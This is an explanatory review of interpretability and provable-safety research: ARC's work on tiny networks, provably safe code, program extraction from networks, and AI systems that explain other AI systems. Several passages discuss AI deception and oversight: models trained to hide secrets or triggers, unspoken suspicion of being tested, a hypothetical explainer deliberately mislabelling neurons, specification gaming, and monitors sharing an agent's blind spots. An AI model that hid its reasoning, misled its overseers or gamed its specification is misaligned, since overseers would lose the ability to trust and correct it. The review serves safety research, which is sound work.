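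Someone asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step. Once those are known, the rest of the calculation is linear and much easier to analyse. But the resulting formula uses only the two largest numbers and leaves out the other eight. The network makes no mistakes when those eight are zero, so its mistakes on ordinary lists must depend on them.

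In August 2026 a commenter on *Returning to ARC* announced a complete solution. According to a summary that the commenter had an AI model write, the method gives an accuracy of 0.953019, the same figure that sampling gives. According to the same summary, the network errs only when two numbers adjacent in rank are too close to separate.

The perfect match is a reason for doubt. A sampled figure has random error, and reducing that error to about one in a million would take roughly 45 billion runs. The figures would also match exactly if the method sorted the network's mistakes on a set of sampled lists by type and then added them up again. That could be a useful description of the mistakes, but it wouldn't be an estimate from the weights. The commenter has kept the code private, so it is hard to tell whether the method did this.

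Just before this, in the same discussion, Christiano said that ARC can't yet succeed even on the simplest networks. He added that he didn't think any other interpretability approach could handle the AlgZoo models either. This sounds harsher than ARC's verdict on its two smallest networks, probably because people analysed those networks by hand, while Christiano wants an automatic method that scales with network size. In June, Michael Winer of ARC had also written that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator must account for a network's structure. He added that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

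### Whether the standard is too strict

By the usual standards of interpretability, the 432-weight network is already fairly well explained. Researchers can describe what several of its neurons do, and one of those descriptions led to a better network. It seems odd to call this a failure just because nobody can deduce the 95.3% figure, which anyone can measure in a second.

Less demanding standards make it easy to mistake an explanation of the task for an explanation of the network. Someone who saw ARC's 22-neuron design and the five matching neurons might conclude that the whole trained network works the same way. A standard that requires predicting how often the network fails exposes that mistake. Christiano points out that ARC's fairly precise idea of what "explain" means makes it obvious that the work isn't done.

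The standard is also looser than safety requires. An estimate off by one percentage point would do worse than sampling on the 432-weight network, and it would be useless for a failure that occurs once in a million uses. ARC considers matching sampling easier than full understanding, but it would regard even matching sampling as a major breakthrough for most of its larger models.

ARC asks for an explanation that captures all of the structure a network has learned, but not every detail. Christiano distinguishes this structure from the exponentially large amount of unstructured detail in the network's behaviour. The estimator can deal with more of that detail as it gets more computing time.

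A stronger objection is that someone can verify a particular property without meeting ARC's standard. Formal verifiers can prove that small changes to an image never change a network's answer, but they don't explain why the network is usually right. If the property that matters for safety is narrow enough, a full explanation may be unnecessary. ARC's standard is more relevant to dangers that nobody can specify that precisely, where developers would want to ask many different questions about the same network.

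Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, doubts that work on the networks that find the second-largest number will help ARC reach its goals. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argues that an explanation of a capable AI should probably concentrate on what the AI knows, a question that makes no sense for a network that compares ten numbers. He also wasn't excited about explaining such networks one at a time, without a method that works for many different ones.

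### Whether tiny networks are a good guide to large ones

A network with a trillion weights is about 31 billion times as large as one with 32. If the largest fully explained network doubled in size every year, it would take 35 years to grow from 32 weights to a trillion. However, the number of weights may be a poor measure of how hard a network is to explain.

Wu and colleagues beat sampling on random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, which have more than 400 times as many weights as the network on which ARC failed. Random weights have no learned structure, so treating their combined effects statistically works well. Some trained networks are also easier to analyze than their size suggests. Gross and colleagues proved their bounds for a network that finds the largest of four numbers. For the same network, ARC approximated the small errors instead of assuming the worst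 about them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

The 432-weight network may be difficult to explain because it has so few neurons. ARC needed 22 neurons to do the task in a way that people can follow, but the trained network has only 16. It may therefore use the same neurons for several purposes, as Anthropic's tiny networks did when they had more features than dimensions. A large network has more room, and Cammarata found more specialised neurons in larger image networks. The five neurons that ARC could explain have few strong connections, like the neurons in OpenAI's weight-sparse models.

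Training networks with 32, 64 and 128 neurons on the same lists of ten numbers could test whether wider networks are easier to explain. If they are, difficulty with tiny networks would be a poor reason for pessimism about large ones. But wider networks might be harder to explain if they spread the same calculation over more neurons.

ARC argues that fully understanding its tiny models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, because language models can easily do the same tasks. A language model may find the second-largest number by a tidier method, but it must have some mechanism for doing so. A full explanation would have to cover that mechanism, the mechanisms for everything else the model can do, and how they all affect one another. A language model's extra capacity might therefore make each mechanism easier to understand without making the whole model easier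 to explain.

There is also no obvious halfway point. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* suggested chess programs, which have a much simpler task than language models. Christiano agreed that they avoid some of the problems with unknown real-world inputs, but he expects finding an explanation of the network itself to be just as hard as it is for a language model.

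## Proposals to replace networks with provably safe code

ARC tries to explain trained networks as they are, but has so far been unable to explain one with 432 weights. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes avoiding this problem by replacing the network with ordinary code. Developers would use a network to discover how to do a task, have AI rewrite what it learned as code, and run that code only if it came with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification.

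### From a trained network to proven code

A program that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s. The proposal has five steps:

1. Train a network on the task. Training finds methods that nobody knows how to write by hand, for example for translating between languages.
2. Write a specification. People keep control of this step, though AI can help them.
3. Turn what the network learned into code. A language model might write the code directly, or an AI with full access to the trained network might extract the algorithm using mechanistic interpretability.
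4. Find a proof that the code meets the specification.
5. Run the code on hardware that refuses to run any program without a valid proof.

AI can write both the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. That program can be very short. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs. People would have to trust the checker, the hardware and the specification, but not the AI that found the proof.

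Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the code to perform worse than the network. Networks learn well because a small change to a weight usually changes the error slightly, so training can improve the weights little by little, whereas changing one character of a Python program usually breaks it. This advantage no longer matters once training is over.

A trained network is already a program made of multiplications, additions and steps such as ReLU, so anyone could write it out line by line as ordinary code. For a network with a trillion weights, that code would be as hard to verify as the network. To be useful, the extraction step has to find code that is much shorter or better organised, and nobody knows whether that is possible for most of what a language model does.

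If the proposal is feasible, it has an important advantage over sparse autoencoders and transcoders. When those methods miss a dangerous feature, the feature stays in the deployed model. Here the extracted program replaces the model, so any mechanism the extraction missed is gone. A bad extraction makes the program perform worse, but the proof still applies to the program that runs.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that this is the only path to guaranteed control. They say Gödel's completeness theorem implies that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. This may be true of the proof that settles which numbers open the electronic lock, namely the factors of its 600-digit number. A system could therefore be safe even if no proof of its safety is known.

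### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro later joined a larger group that described a family of such approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The group defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components, and grades possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide.

| Component | Purpose | A weak version | A strong version |
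|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's outputs affect the world | A simulator that learned from data and that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | Ordinary language that another AI interprets | Formal rules for everything people might want |
| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | A standard set of tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

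The guarantee can be a proven limit on the probability of failure instead of a proof that failure is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

In this framework, replacing the network with code is only one option. The AI can remain as poorly understood as it is now if the verifier can show that its outputs are acceptable. In a self-driving car, for instance, networks could do most of the driving while a monitor checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system with a smaller set of proven properties takes over. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly allow for an AI that nobody understands, as long as it supplies a safety proof for each action it recommends.

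These designs don't depend on interpretability, so they could work even if extraction fails. They do need a specification and a world model.

### Turning small networks into Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the extraction step. The team, which included Tegmark, built a fully automatic method called MIPS and tried it on 62 simple tasks with lists of numbers, such as keeping a running total. For each task, they looked for the smallest recurrent network that got every answer right, and they left out tasks that no network had learned perfectly.

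MIPS works from the network's hidden state, the values it carries from one step to the next. In a network that adds binary numbers, thousands of recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters. The four clusters represented the possible values of two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. In networks that work with whole numbers, the states lie on a regular grid. For example, if the recorded values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the values as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

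After this relabelling, a table can list what the network does in each state, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. If b is the carried digit and c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the formulas for addition are

- digit to write = b XOR c XOR d
- new carry = 1 if b + c + d is more than 1, and otherwise 0.

The program uses the addition method children learn at school, applied to binary numbers. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to write a proof by hand that the program correctly adds any binary numbers, including ones they had never tested. For this one task, they had gone from a trained network to proven code.

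MIPS also simplifies the weights before it looks for a program. Without this step, the resulting program can be unreadable. One program for adding up the last five numbers started with variables set to 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and updated them with formulas such as −b + c + 190. With the simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons for the failures. Sometimes the hidden states were too noisy to fit a grid exactly, so the table had a few wrong entries and no simple formula matched it. A person could still look at the table and guess the formula. Other networks used continuously varying quantities instead of separate states, for example to find the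 most common number in a list.

MIPS extracted a program for addition in binary but failed in every base from 3 to 7. It also failed to extract one for tracking the largest number so far in a sequence, a computation that ARC's researchers found by hand in two neurons of their 432-weight network.

### Extraction since 2024

Later work has dealt with some of these problems. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer whose internal values become discrete during training, which makes a program easier to extract. It did about as well as MIPS on the tasks both were tested on, and it also worked on tasks with continuous intermediate values. But like OpenAI's weight-sparse models, it has to be built for the purpose.

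Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated small transformers of a standard design into a programming language whose operations match what a transformer does. The translation is exact if one rescaling step in the transformer can be replaced with a simpler one, but it can be very long. The translation of a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a text had 16,201,616 lines. They then removed everything that made little difference to the model's answers, leaving a three-line program that counts the characters and picks the one with the highest count.

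This worked mainly for models that had learned a general method. The researchers trained models on inputs of up to about 50 characters and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They extracted programs for the eight algorithmic tasks on which a model could handle the longer inputs, but not for the three on which no model could. They also trained models to recognise strings that follow simple rules, such as balanced brackets. Extraction succeeded for 9 of the 14 sets of rules on which a model could handle longer inputs, and for none of the other 3.

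Huang and colleagues think the failures occurred because the models probably rely on a tangle of rough rules that no short program can express. If so, better extraction tools wouldn't help much. They doubt that a simple program could express a whole language model, though it might express some of the model's individual skills. They counted an extraction as a success if the program matched the model on at least 90% of random inputs, which is far too low a threshold for verifying the model itself.

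In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of small networks directly, without training them. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated this for the video game Breakout and then tested the reverse. They gave one of Astra's networks, with 20,486 weights, to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to turn it into Python without running the network. Both finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

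That network has 47 times as many weights as the one ARC couldn't explain, but Astra had designed it as a program. Only 815 of its weights were nonzero, and its neurons worked like on/off switches. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in 21 language-task networks that Takehi and colleagues had released. Exactly zero was the value of 99% of their parameters, and nearly all the rest were small integers or powers of two. Decompiling such a network recovers a program that someone had already built into it.

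Trained networks were much harder. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment and gave Astra the weights. It identified where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. In Whac-A-Mole, it reported that the player catches a mole by stepping on it. The player has to hit the mole with a separate action, so a program based on Astra's reading would lose the game.

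Some tasks may not have a short program to find. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, the network got 50% right on average. Comparing each picture with the average picture of each digit gets 82%, and a trained network of the same size gets 97%. The result suggests that much of what a network learns in training is hard to write down as rules, though the experiment didn't test extraction, because Astra had not seen any of the pictures.

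Another option is to skip extraction and have AI write a network that is easy to verify. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) does this for networks that choose actions, so that existing verification tools can check them. *Spec2Weights* (2026) also certifies networks that a language model writes from a specification. The drawback is that the AI must already have a method for the task. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to start from trained networks because training produces methods that nobody could have written.

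*BlockCert* (2025) stays closer to existing models. It replaces blocks of a transformer with explicit substitutes and attaches a certificate that a small program can check. The certificate records how well the substitute matches the original block on a particular set of data, so it doesn't cover other inputs.

### Proofs are easier to find than specifications

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct. They were hopeful about proofs because an AI system had recently proved 82.6% of the theorems in a test based on Metamath. AI has since gone much further. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was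 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Nobody had to read all 17 million lines to know that the proof was correct, so length no longer looks like a serious obstacle to proofs about large programs. Such proofs could still be difficult in other ways.

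However, the Riemann hypothesis has been a precise statement since 1859, so Claude didn't have to work out what to prove. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would first require defining harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, which requires interpretability.

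A simpler substitute can also fail. If the specification counts a chatbot's output as harmful only when the user ends up in hospital, the chatbot could meet it by persuading sick people to stay at home. The better an AI is at finding plans, the more likely it is to find one like this.

One reply is to start with properties that are easy to define. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add the examples of DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working after a set time. These guarantees would be valuable, though a synthesiser that blocks known pathogens could still make a new one.

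It can also be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, but "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly easy to define in terms of positions and speeds. The specification could also include a trained network to recognise things like pedestrians. The guarantee would then depend on that network being right, much as ARC's estimates depend on its catastrophe detector.

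Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two of them conflict. This should help, but probably less than AI has helped with proofs, because no program can check whether a specification captures what people want. A program can check whether a proof is valid, so an AI can make millions of attempts and keep one that works.

Their last reply is that almost every approach to AI safety needs some formal definition of good behaviour, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. This is partly true, but a proof covers only what was already written down, whereas a tester can recognise a harm that nobody thought of and add it to the list.

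### Proofs about code and events in the world

Even a perfect specification of a program's outputs may not be enough, because people mostly care about what happens afterwards. A program might provably output only molecules of a certain type, but whether one of them is poisonous depends on human cells. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues include a world model, and any guarantee is only as good as that model. They give a simple formula for the effect of errors in it. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

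(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million, that is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubts that provably safe AI is feasible and notes that a proof based on current physics might no longer be relevant when our theories change. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely reliable under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Physics seems a smaller worry than biology or human behaviour, where we have no comparably reliable theories.

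There are also more ordinary gaps between a proof and a running machine. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs for the hardware too, along with sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys. For software, *TorchLean* (2026) warns that certification often doesn't cover the program that people actually run. It defines networks in Lean so that the proof and the running network share one definition, but it still relies on some fast low-level code that it doesn't verify.

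A more general objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For instance, if the proof covers everything a person might do, the model doesn't have to predict exactly what the person will do. They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that work, which would show that accurate enough models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can read or check.

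AI agents make this harder because much of their thinking can happen outside the model. An agent can keep notes in files, use other companies' software, write new programs and start copies of itself. Even if someone proved that a program correctly follows every instruction it reads from a file, the program could still do almost anything, depending on what is in the file. Explaining or verifying only the agent's network has the same weakness.

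Tegmark and Omohundro would deal with this by building all powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a safety proof, including any the agent writes. This would require worldwide standards for every chip capable of running dangerous AI. A company could take a more modest step on its own by verifying the software that controls which files, accounts and machines the agent can reach. That would limit the agent's actions regardless of how it makes decisions, but it would do little about what the agent persuades people to do.

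### Behaviour that has no shortcut

Some critics doubt that anyone can predict a complex AI's behavior from its internals. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between. Other systems, such as many ecosystems, may have no such shortcut, a property called computational irreducibility, and the only way to learn what they will do is to let them run. If an advanced AI interacting with the world is like an ecosystem in this respect, nobody will be able to predict what it will do by studying its weights.

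The critics accept that rough predictions are sometimes possible. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas follow simple laws, even though nobody can track every molecule. The critics think simple safety measures, such as limiting the actions an AI can take, are more likely to work than a detailed study of its circuits.

A proof can also establish a fact about a program without predicting everything the program will do. Suppose a program starts with the number 0 and at each step either adds 2 or subtracts 2, depending on a very complicated calculation. There may be no way to find the number after a billion steps without running all of them. But it is easy to prove that the number will always be even, because adding 2 to an even number or subtracting 2 from it gives another even number.

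Developers who follow Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal would need to verify only the program they run, not every possible program. They could reject any program that is too hard to verify, though they may have to reject the most capable ones.

How much provably safe code helps depends on which safety properties can be proved without knowing why a program acts as it does. "Never opens a file outside this folder" can be, because a proof only has to cover each instruction that opens a file. "Never manipulates the user" probably can't, because the same sentence can be honest advice to one person and manipulation of another.

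## Using AI models to explain AI models

To show that a model won't manipulate people, developers would probably need to know why it acts as it does. But large models have far too many parts for people to study one by one. Qwen3-32B, for example, has about 1.6 million MLP neurons. A researcher who spent ten minutes on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than 130 years. At the same rate, the 34 million features in Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet would take about 2,800 years, not counting the time needed to work out how the features interact. Researchers have therefore turned to automated interpretability, which uses AI models to produce or test explanations of other AI models.

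### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the labelling of single neurons. Their method has three steps:

1. An explainer model, GPT-4, reads passages of text along with a neuron's activation on each word, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
2. A simulator, also GPT-4, reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each word of other passages, without seeing the real values.
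3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations. The score is close to 1 if they rise and fall together and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron responds to the names of months. With invented numbers, two possible descriptions would score as follows on one sentence.

| | We | may | meet | in | May | or | June | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | |
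| Predicted from "names of months" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "words that start with M" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

A description can't score well just by sounding right, but its score depends on the passages. Both descriptions would score equally well on "See you in May."

OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, with a score for each description. The vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about 1 in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described weren't very interesting. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and the method worked less well on larger models. Scores improved when a larger model wrote the descriptions, or when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description.

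Even a high score shows only what a neuron responds to. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences, and the description "full stops" would score equally well in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later tested whether GPT-2's neurons affected how the model used the concepts in their descriptions. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no such effect.

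Newer methods test these effects directly, as Tigges and colleagues did with their descriptions of Qwen neurons. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that treats each description as a hypothesis, tests it repeatedly and records every test.

### Agents that run experiments

Agents can also study circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of a known circuit and asked it to work out what each one does. In each round, the agent read its latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments. For example, it could check which words an attention head attends to, or replace a component's output with the output that component produces on a different prompt. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool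 calls per component.

The agent's explanations of six circuits came fairly close to those that human researchers had published. But a simpler system, in which Claude wrote its explanations straight away from a fixed set of results, did about as well.

Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. Without running any experiments, it could list the heads in GPT-2's circuit for the Mary and John task by number and describe what they do. GPT-5, which judged whether the agent's explanations matched the human ones, had memorised this circuit too. To test whether Claude was using its experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into them. Its performance dropped sharply once more than 70% of the data was scrambled, so it wasn't relying on memory alone.

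The published explanations weren't always reliable either. Researchers had described one head in another model as attending to the previous word, but across 150 texts it attended most to that word only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head correctly could lose marks for it.

Haklay and colleagues tried a test that needs no expert or judge. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's behaviour. The test scores a set of groups from −1 to 1 by how well it puts similar heads together. For GPT-2's Mary and John circuit, the researchers' published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The test can show that heads belong together, but not that a description of their job is right.

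Another way to avoid memorised answers is to use new circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 circuits from small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. The circuits averaged about two components each, and the agents were told in advance which components were involved.

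| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components put in the right one of five categories | 74% | 79% | 76% |
| Quality of component descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Circuits whose overall task the agent identified | 63% | 75% | 83% |
| Attempts to run code that worked | 52% | 93% | 80% |

These models usually started with sensible hypotheses but failed more often at testing them, because the test plan was incomplete, the code didn't run or the agent never settled on an answer. Newer models probably make fewer coding mistakes, but a badly designed test is harder to notice because it can run without an error. Using the same method, Claude also correctly explained 8 of the 10 components in a circuit that Llama-3-8B had learned for adding three numbers.

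A well-written report can hide mistakes in the research behind it. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI evaluator that reruns the code from agents' interpretability research, which often failed. In one case, an agent had reported a score of 0.66, but rerunning the code gave 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three reruns.

### Models that read activations

Some explainers take a model's activations as input and describe them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it studies. Its prompt contains placeholder symbols, and at each one the researchers change the oracle's own activation h to

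h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where v is an activation from the model under study. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it.

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers, including what instructions the model had received and which words came just before or after. They were then tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. When the secret was a hidden instruction, an oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool.

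Guessing a word correctly a fifth of the time is far better than chance, but it means four out of five answers are wrong. The oracles weren't trained to express uncertainty, so they often answer even when their confidence is low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their own oracles' scores by about 10%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or in deployment", and puts the options in both orders in case the oracle is biased towards one position.

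An oracle can also answer "no" wrongly. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. Even a right answer may not reveal much about the model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from the text, as any reader could.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to audit Claude Opus 4.6, describe an activation without needing a question, which could hint at what to find. Activations rebuilt from these descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the real ones. But the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and further training didn't reduce it. One description of a passage on Korean history named a book that the passage didn't mention. The researchers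 trusted general themes more than details, and trusted claims more when they appeared at several neighbouring words.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) slowed the growth of false claims in three families of open models by predicting the range of activations that fit a description instead of a single one. Describing every position in a transcript is still impractical beyond about ten thousand positions, because each description is about 500 words or word pieces long.

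Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a more basic objection. If the second network can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must identify the activation, but it may not explain what the activation does, just as a number plate identifies a car without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still did better at classifying the same activations.

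### Explanations that help experts find mistakes

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice when the model is wrong. By this standard, even a clear explanation fails if it makes someone trust a wrong answer.

The agenda's eight research questions cover a process that starts with an expert's question. An agent turns the question into hypotheses about the model's internals, tests them and explains the result in the expert's terms. The expert can then ask for a correction, and the agent changes the model permanently and checks for side effects. For example, a doctor might learn that a model linked a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because the deficiency is common at the patient's age, but know that this assumption doesn't hold for the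 patient. Barez contrasts the agent's explicit hypothesis testing with activation oracles, which learn to translate activations directly into words.

This is still a proposal, but testing it is practical. Researchers could plant errors in a model's answers and count how many of the errors experts catch with and without the explanations.

The test depends on the expert being right. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and is short of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the explanation shows that it gave too little weight to the flight and to jet lag. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs, so permanently correcting the model towards jet lag could make it more dangerous. The problem would be worse in areas where AI outperforms every expert.

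### Where the checking can stop

An AI model used to explain another model is usually itself a neural network that nobody fully understands. If a second model checks the explainer's work, someone has to check the second model, and so on. This regress ends only with a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, and whether such a check exists depends on what the explainer produces.

| What the explainer produces | How to check it | What people still have to trust |
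|---|---|---|
| A proof that a network meets a specification | Run a proof checker | The checker and the specification |
| A program that should match the network | Run both on the same inputs | That they also match on other inputs |
| A prediction of what changing an activation will do | Make the change in the original model | That the result holds on other inputs |
| A claim about the training data | Look at the data | That the data caused the behaviour |
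| A label, or a claim about what the model believes | Ask a person or another model whether it fits | The judge |

Proofs require the least trust in the explainer, since a false explanation can't produce a false guarantee. Programs are also easy to check in part. Goworek and colleagues did this with their Breakout network, though only on a sample of game states.

Descriptions in ordinary language can lead to similar checks. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples with prompts translated into English and answers left in the original language. Readers can check these examples without relying on the descriptions.

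They also tested a description by changing it. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description of its activations at the end of the first line indicated a plan to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words with "mouse" and its equivalents, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. About half of the time, the model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used.

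Claims about beliefs are harder to settle. The descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never stated this suspicion. The rate fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards the suspicion and fell when they steered it away. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they argue that it could be a reaction to artificial wording rather than a belief about being tested, because such a reaction would change in the same way.

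One response is to change the model under study. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trains it so that a simple probe can check individual claims about its activations. The tests used stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the researchers knew exactly which claims were true, but real conversations don't come with that information.

Spot checks work much less well if the explainer is trying to mislead people. Suppose it labels 1.6 million neurons and deliberately gives false labels to the 10 that matter. Someone who checks 1,000 labels at random has about a 0.6% chance of finding a false one. A program could test every label by switching off each neuron in turn, which would be much better, but it would still cover only a sample of texts.

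This risk is greater when the explainer is a copy of the model it studies, as with activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. If the original has learned to hide something, the copy may have learned to hide it too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the autoencoder may still be honest, because its training rewards putting as much information as possible into the description. They also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

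People could instead use an older or smaller explainer that they have more reason to trust. Willison (2026) found that Qwen 3.8 27B, running on a laptop, could interpret the weights in one of Takehi and colleagues' examples. It is unclear whether such a model could explain a much more capable one.

### Whether checking is easier than finding

Optimists reply that people don't need to trust an AI model's explanations if checking them is easier than finding them. A short program can check a proof that no person could have written, and one experiment can test a prediction that took months to think of. On this view, AI could do nearly all the work of interpretability while people control the tests.

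Anthropic's automated alignment researchers show how well AI models can do research on other models when a good test exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and benchmarks measured which methods worked.

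The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which experienced human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

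The benchmarks measured whether a method worked, not whether anyone understood why. To make the work easier to follow, each agent had to write a short paper on its method before seeing any results, and couldn't change the paper afterwards. A monitor then compared the paper with the code. The monitor and the agents were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed the same things as the agents. The operating system blocked the agents from reading the unseen benchmark data, so that protection didn't depend on Claude's judgement.

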